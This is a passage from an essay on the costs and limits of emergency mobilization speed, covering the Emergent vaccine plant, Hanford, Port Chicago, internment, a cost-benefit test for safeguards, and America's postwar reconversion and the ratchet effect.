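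The investigators were Democrats examining a contract that the Trump administration had awarded. Emergent's former chief executive, Robert Kramer, puts more responsibility on the government, arguing in a *Notice of Removal* (2026) that federal officials decided how the company's plants would be used and which vaccines had priority. He has an interest in stressing federal control because he is trying to move an insider-trading case against him into federal court. If he is right, officials were even more to blame for putting two vaccines in a weak plant. They could have avoided this by preparing a better plant before the pandemic.

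### The cost of waiting

It is easier to count the doses a hurried plant ruined than the deaths a slower program would have caused. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modeled what would have happened in 185 countries without COVID-19 vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include deaths that doctors never attributed to the virus.

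The lower figure averages 1.2 million deaths prevented a month. A one-month delay could have led to more or fewer deaths than that, because the benefit varied greatly from month to month and frightened people might have stayed at home longer. John Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed a much less deadly virus, estimated in 2025 that vaccines had saved only about 2.5 million lives by late 2024. Even that averages more than 50,000 a month, so in a pandemic a precaution that adds a month's delay has to prevent a great deal of harm to be justified.

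### People who had no say

At Hanford, the government saved time by exposing the neighbors to radiation. Fuel fresh from a reactor contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. In 1945 Los Alamos needed plutonium urgently, so Hanford's operators sometimes dissolved fuel after little more than a month of cooling, and the iodine escaped through the chimneys. It settled on pastures and reached children through milk. Another 60 days of cooling would have left

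2^(−60/8) ≈ 0.6 percent

as much iodine. The government didn't tell the public about these releases until 1986. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived nearby as children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses, but the residents had still taken a risk that nobody asked them to accept.

The Department of Energy estimated in 2025 that the rest of Hanford's cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Even the lower figure is about ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. But most of the waste dates from the Cold War, as the site kept producing plutonium until the late 1980s, so the hurry of 1943 to 1945 accounts for only a small part of the cost.

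Speed also contributed to the danger at Port Chicago, a naval depot in California where Black sailors loaded ammunition under white officers. The Navy gave the men little or no training in handling explosives, and officers raced the loading crews against each other and bet on the results. On July 17, 1944, an explosion killed 320 people, 202 of them Black sailors. Investigators never established what set it off, so it is not certain that haste was the cause.

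Three weeks later, 258 of the surviving sailors refused to go back to loading ammunition. The Navy convicted 50 of them of mutiny and sentenced them to between 8 and 15 years in prison, though it released nearly all of them in early 1946. In 2024 it exonerated the men. The pressure to load ships quickly may explain the lack of training, but not why the Navy gave this work only to Black sailors.

Manhattan Project doctors wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so they could set safe limits for workers. Between 1945 and 1947, they and their successors injected it into 18 hospital patients, nearly all of whom almost certainly had not given informed consent. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized at Oak Ridge after a car accident. The research was urgent in the spring of 1945, but 15 of the 18 injections took place after Japan surrendered. Asking for consent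 would hardly have delayed the research, although some patients would surely have refused.

The removal of Japanese Americans didn't make mobilization faster. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. The Army then forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, around two-thirds of them citizens, out of their homes and into camps, without charges or trials. This took farmers and other workers from their jobs when labor was becoming scarce, and the camps used lumber, trains and guards.

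Officials claimed that removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast would prevent spying and sabotage. In Hawaii, which was much closer to Japan, people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population, and the economy depended on them. The government detained fewer than 2,000 there, and the islands continued to function. A federal commission concluded in 1983 that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

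A country could match the speed of American aircraft production without repeating internment, so treating internment as something that speed required would wrongly excuse it. Emergency powers did make internment easier, because one signature replaced hearings and the courts deferred to the Army. The same powers also let officials do useful things quickly, such as requisition machinery, so anyone who proposes them has to consider how else officials might use them.

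### Safeguard or delay

A step in a process is worth its time if it prevents more harm than the wait causes. Let *p* be the chance that it catches a fault nobody would otherwise notice, *H* the harm that fault would do, *b* the cost of each month's wait and *t* the months it adds to the critical path. Officials should keep the step if

*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-month test has a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that would do $30 billion of damage. The test's expected value is $1.5 billion, so it is worth keeping only if a month's delay costs less than that. If the test can run alongside other work, it adds no delay, and almost any chance of finding a fault justifies it. Checking Social Security numbers and reading old reports of jaundice would have added almost no delay.

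A step has a *p* of zero if it can't detect the fault or if nobody acts on its findings. A larger flu vaccine trial in 1976 would not have detected the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, though it might have found more common problems. Emergent's inspectors found the weakness in June 2020, but the inspection prevented little because the plant kept operating.

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. With a large enough *b*, it would justify injecting patients with plutonium without their consent. Consent and a fair hearing therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the sum, even when they take time.

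Agencies rarely know *p*. They could look up how often a check led to a change, but that would miss the cheats it discouraged from applying. For small loans, an agency could skip one check for a random sample of applications and pay them. It could then audit all of these, along with a sample that had gone through the check. If both groups contained about the same amount of fraud, the check would mostly be adding delay. The test would work only if fraudsters didn't know about it. Nobody should try this with reactors, where engineers have to judge a safeguard by working out how an accident would happen and whether the safeguard would stop it.

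## What happened when the emergencies ended

The American war economy shrank much faster than it had grown. Henderson (2010) reports in *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* that the armed forces fell from 12.0 million people in August 1945 to 2.7 million the following July, or about 28,000 a day. By mid-1947 fewer than 1.6 million remained. Federal purchases dropped from 44 percent of national output in 1944 to 8.9 percent in 1948. The speed of war production mostly did not last, though some wartime taxes and powers remained for decades.

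### Back to civilian work

Within days of Japan's surrender, the armed services canceled tens of thousands of contracts. Each cancellation left a company with half-finished weapons, unpaid suppliers and a claim against the government. After the First World War, disputes over such claims had dragged on for years. In February 1944, Bernard Baruch and his colleague John Hancock had proposed ways to avoid a repeat, and Congress had passed the Contract Settlement Act that July. The act let agencies negotiate final settlements, make partial payments in the meantime and clear government property out of plants so that civilian work could start.

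Officials improvised much of reconversion, the return to civilian production. According to *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (1996), they had no detailed plans for it because most of them expected the Pacific war to last another six months to a year.

Factories could restart quickly but took much longer to reach full output. The War Production Board authorized car production in May 1945, and Ford finished its first civilian car on July 3. The industry did not match its 1941 output until 1948, even though the first postwar models were close copies of those from 1942. Strikes and steel shortages caused much of the delay. Even so, three years is a long time for factories to return to their earlier output of a familiar product. By comparison, AI 2027 expects converted car plants to increase robot production tenfold in about four months.

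### The slump that economists feared

In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that if the war ended suddenly and the government rushed to demobilize, drop price controls and cut its deficit, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" any economy had faced. A year later, in The New Republic's *Unemployment Ahead*, he advised that cuts in government spending should not exceed the growth of civilian spending by more than $10 billion in any six-month period.

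*Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) shows that government spending fell by $41.9 billion, at annual rates, between the third quarter of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946. Private spending rose by $25.9 billion, which left a gap of $16 billion. Yet unemployment averaged only 3.5 percent from September 1945 to the end of 1948.

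Samuelson's conditions were only partly met, since price controls stayed in force until the summer of 1946. But official forecasters made a similar mistake without attaching his conditions. The more favorable of Hagen's two projections, made just after the surrender, was for 8.1 million unemployed in early 1946. The actual number was about 2.7 million.

Hagen and Kirkpatrick give three main reasons for the error. Many discharged servicemen rested before looking for work. Manufacturers kept workers on while they retooled, partly because wartime profits taxes meant that a dollar of wages cost some of them only 14.5 cents. Consumers also spent more than expected, especially on food. *Negative stimulus 1946* (Cochrane, 2012) quotes the economist Lawrence Klein as saying that those who had warned of deflation should have been giving the opposite advice.

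The low unemployment rate makes the change look smoother than it was. In the eleven months to July 1946, the armed forces lost 9.3 million people, while civilian employment grew by 4.2 million and unemployment by 1.5 million. The difference, about 3.6 million, is the net number of people who left the labor force, including students, resting veterans and women who had left war jobs or lost them. If all of them had looked for work without finding it, unemployment would have been about 9 percent, still far below the rates of the 1930s.

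### Savings, veterans and investors

Textbooks usually credit the postwar boom to household savings and unmet demand. Families had saved about a quarter of their after-tax income in the middle years of the war, when there were few cars or refrigerators to buy. The economic historian Robert Higgs objects that families did not spend this money afterward. Cash and bank deposits rose from $151 billion in November 1945 to $168.5 billion two years later. Households paid for their purchases by saving less of their new income, and the saving rate fell to 4.3 percent in 1947.

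This disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a purchase moves money from the buyer's account to the seller's, so total deposits need not fall. A family with money in the bank can also afford to stop adding to it.

The GI Bill, which Roosevelt signed in June 1944, paid veterans' tuition, guaranteed their home loans and gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. It can't explain much of the low unemployment after the war. About 800,000 veterans were studying under it in September 1946, and if all of them had been unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would have been only 1.4 percentage points higher.

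Higgs mainly credits investors, who he thinks had feared for their property under Roosevelt's New Deal and became confident once a friendlier administration removed the wartime controls. Private investment nearly tripled in 1946. But half the executives polled in May 1944 already expected their companies to do better after the war than before it. Roosevelt was still president, so their optimism can't have begun with his death, although businesspeople were by then running many of the war agencies.

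### Strikes and rising prices

Most unions had promised not to strike during the war. In 1946, about 4.6 million workers went on strike, more than in any earlier year. Veterans came home to a severe housing shortage. Consumer prices rose by 18 percent during 1946 and another 9 percent in 1947.

Price controls ended in stages. They lapsed on June 30, 1946, after President Truman vetoed a weaker version, and within a month food prices had risen 12.9 percent and meat prices 29.6 percent. Congress restored limited controls in July. Truman ended nearly all of them on November 9, four days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Part of the jump in prices reflected increases that the controls had hidden, because official prices did not account for shortages of goods such as meat.

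### Did output really fall by a fifth?

Official figures show real GDP falling by 20.6 percent in 1946, more than in any year of the Depression. Higgs argues that neither this collapse nor the wartime boom in the same figures happened. GDP adds up different goods by their prices, and the government controlled prices during the war. Like Alexander Field, Higgs distrusts wartime prices for this reason, but he goes further and thinks the totals mean very little.

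His alternative measure, which leaves out all military spending, shows a wartime slump and a postwar boom. With 1939 output set at 100, the index rises to 119 in 1941, falls to 102 in 1943 and reaches 145 in 1946.

Samuelson predicted in 1944 that people would soon call war prosperity an illusion, and conceded that there was "a small bit of truth" in the argument. But manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, according to Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), so the evidence for recovery from the Depression doesn't depend on wartime figures. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, thought that in a war for survival, victory should count as a goal alongside consumption, which would mean including bombers in national output.

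Higgs's argument weakens wartime GDP growth as evidence of how fast an economy can produce things that people want. It doesn't affect counts of aircraft or ships, because those don't depend on prices.

Higgs (2004) reports in *Wartime Socialization of Investment* that from 1942 to 1945 the government's net investment was $99.4 billion, most of it of little use after the war, while private net investment was minus $6.2 billion. Private owners were wearing out buildings and machines faster than they replaced them. A country can do this for a few years, but eventually it has to divert steel and labor from the mobilization to repairs.

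### The ratchet effect

After the wars, governments shrank only part of the way back to their earlier size. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that British government spending grew from 9 percent of national output in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955, mostly in jumps around the two world wars. They called this the displacement effect. In settled times, the level of tax that voters will tolerate limits what a government can spend. A war makes people accept higher taxes, and many go on accepting them afterward. Wars also reveal social problems, such as poor health and housing, that people then expect the government to deal with.

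Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes a similar "ratchet effect" in five stages. Government grows at its normal rate, expands suddenly in a crisis, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks partway, then returns to normal growth from a higher level. A ratchet leaves government larger than it would have been without the crisis. If spending starts at 100 and normally grows 3 percent a year, it will reach about 134 after ten years. If it instead rises to 300 in a war and falls back to 130 by then, it is higher than before the war, but there has been no ratchet because it is still below 134.

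Higgs is more concerned with government's power to direct the economy than with its spending. He thinks governments take over that power in a crisis partly because ordering people to do things hides the cost. The wartime Army paid a private $50 a month. If a draftee would have volunteered only for $200, just a quarter of the cost of his service appeared in the budget. Higgs attributes governments' failure to give up all of this power afterward mainly to a change in beliefs. He argues that people who have lived under controls, and seen elections and churches survive, are less alarmed when new controls are proposed.

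### What lasted and what lapsed

| Measure | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Closed in November 1945 |
| Sugar rationing | May 1942 | Ended in June 1947 |
| Rent control | 1942 | A version still covers some New York apartments |
| Mass income tax | 1942–43 | Still in force |
| Defense Production Act | September 1950 | Several powers lapsed in 1953, others survived |
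| Britain's Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | Most temporary powers expired within two years |
| US COVID public health emergency | January 2020 | Ended in May 2023 |

The measures that lasted were usually ones whose repeal would have hurt somebody. Tenants wanted to keep rent control, and the government needed the income tax. Between 1945 and 1948, federal revenue fell only from $44.4 billion to $41.4 billion, and the lowest tax rate fell from 23 to 16.6 percent, still well above the 4 percent of 1939. By contrast, hardly anybody missed sugar rationing when it ended. The war agencies had 151,551 employees in 1945, according to Econlib, who stood to lose their jobs but could not keep the agencies open.

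The Defense Production Act shows how experience with emergency powers can outlast the powers themselves. Most wartime economic powers had lapsed by 1950, so when North Korea invaded the South that June, Truman needed a new law. He signed one 75 days later. It revived priority orders, government loans for new plants, and wage and price controls, all of which officials had used a few years earlier. That experience probably shortened the decision time. Congress let the wage and price controls expire in 1953 but kept the priority orders and loans, and the government used the act again for COVID-19 vaccines.

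### Testing the theory

Statistical tests give conflicting results on whether government spending stays higher after emergencies. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, examined British data back to 1836 and found four lasting shifts in spending as a share of GDP, two of which coincided with major upheavals. In American federal spending since 1800, only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression are clear after adjusting for war-related costs, such as veterans' pensions, and for each year's dependence on the last. Without those adjustments, ratchets also seem to follow the Civil War and the Second World War. The two clear ratchets occurred near the time of a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending, which may have had other causes.

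Peacock and Wiseman also removed war-related costs and still found jumps in the British figures. The countries may differ because bombing and evacuation affected British civilians far more directly. It is hard to be sure with only two world wars to study.

Higgs replies in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that the most important legacies are institutions and beliefs, which spending figures do not measure. He has a point, because even a large program can take years to affect the budget. Social Security became law in 1935 but, according to Econlib, did not greatly affect federal spending until two decades later. However, a theory about beliefs is hard to refute. Researchers could test it better by listing every power a legislature granted in an emergency, checking which were still in force ten years later, and doing the same for ordinary laws passed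 in those years.

Sweden is another difficulty for the theory, because it built a large government while staying out of both world wars. Readers on Econlib (2014) replied that the wars put neutral Sweden through a crisis too. One also pointed out that the American income tax amendment came just before the First World War, so some of the growth in government would probably have happened anyway.

It is too early to tell whether the pandemic caused a lasting rise in government spending. Pearson's *Public spending and receipts* examines this possible displacement effect in Britain, where spending rose from about 40 percent of GDP to more than 50 percent and was still around 44 percent three years later. Higher interest rates and help with energy bills account for some of the remaining increase.

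### Why the speed did not last

Exhaustion probably explains only part of the slowdown after the Second World War. People were tired. The average manufacturing week fell from 45 hours in 1944 to 40 in 1946, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers in Manila protested because the Army had slowed their return home. But if exhaustion were the whole explanation, a rested country should have moved as fast in the next war. American military aircraft production roughly tripled between 1950 and 1953, during the Korean War, whereas it had grown eightfold in the two years after 1940. The comparison is rough because jets were harder to build and the war was smaller.

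Several groups also regained the power to block government plans. Unions could strike, companies could refuse government work, and Congress could reject a president's controls. Most of these were old rights they had given up for the war. Most of the environmental reviews and lawsuits that now slow construction came after 1970, so they don't explain the slowdown of 1946.

The loss of a single goal probably mattered most. In 1943 officials could divide the country's steel between tanks and ships because nearly everyone agreed that winning the war came first. Officials in 1946 had no way to judge whether one family needed a car more than its neighbor needed a stove, and a market was much better at allocating such goods. The government could still move quickly in peacetime when it had one urgent goal. For example, the Navy committed itself to the Polaris submarine missile in December 1956 and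 sent the first submarine armed with it on patrol in November 1960.

Some wartime methods survived in peacetime where enough customers wanted the same product. From 1947 the builder William Levitt put up thousands of nearly identical houses on Long Island for veterans and their families. He divided construction into more than two dozen steps and gave each crew one, much as the shipyards had done. At the peak, his crews finished more than 30 houses a day.
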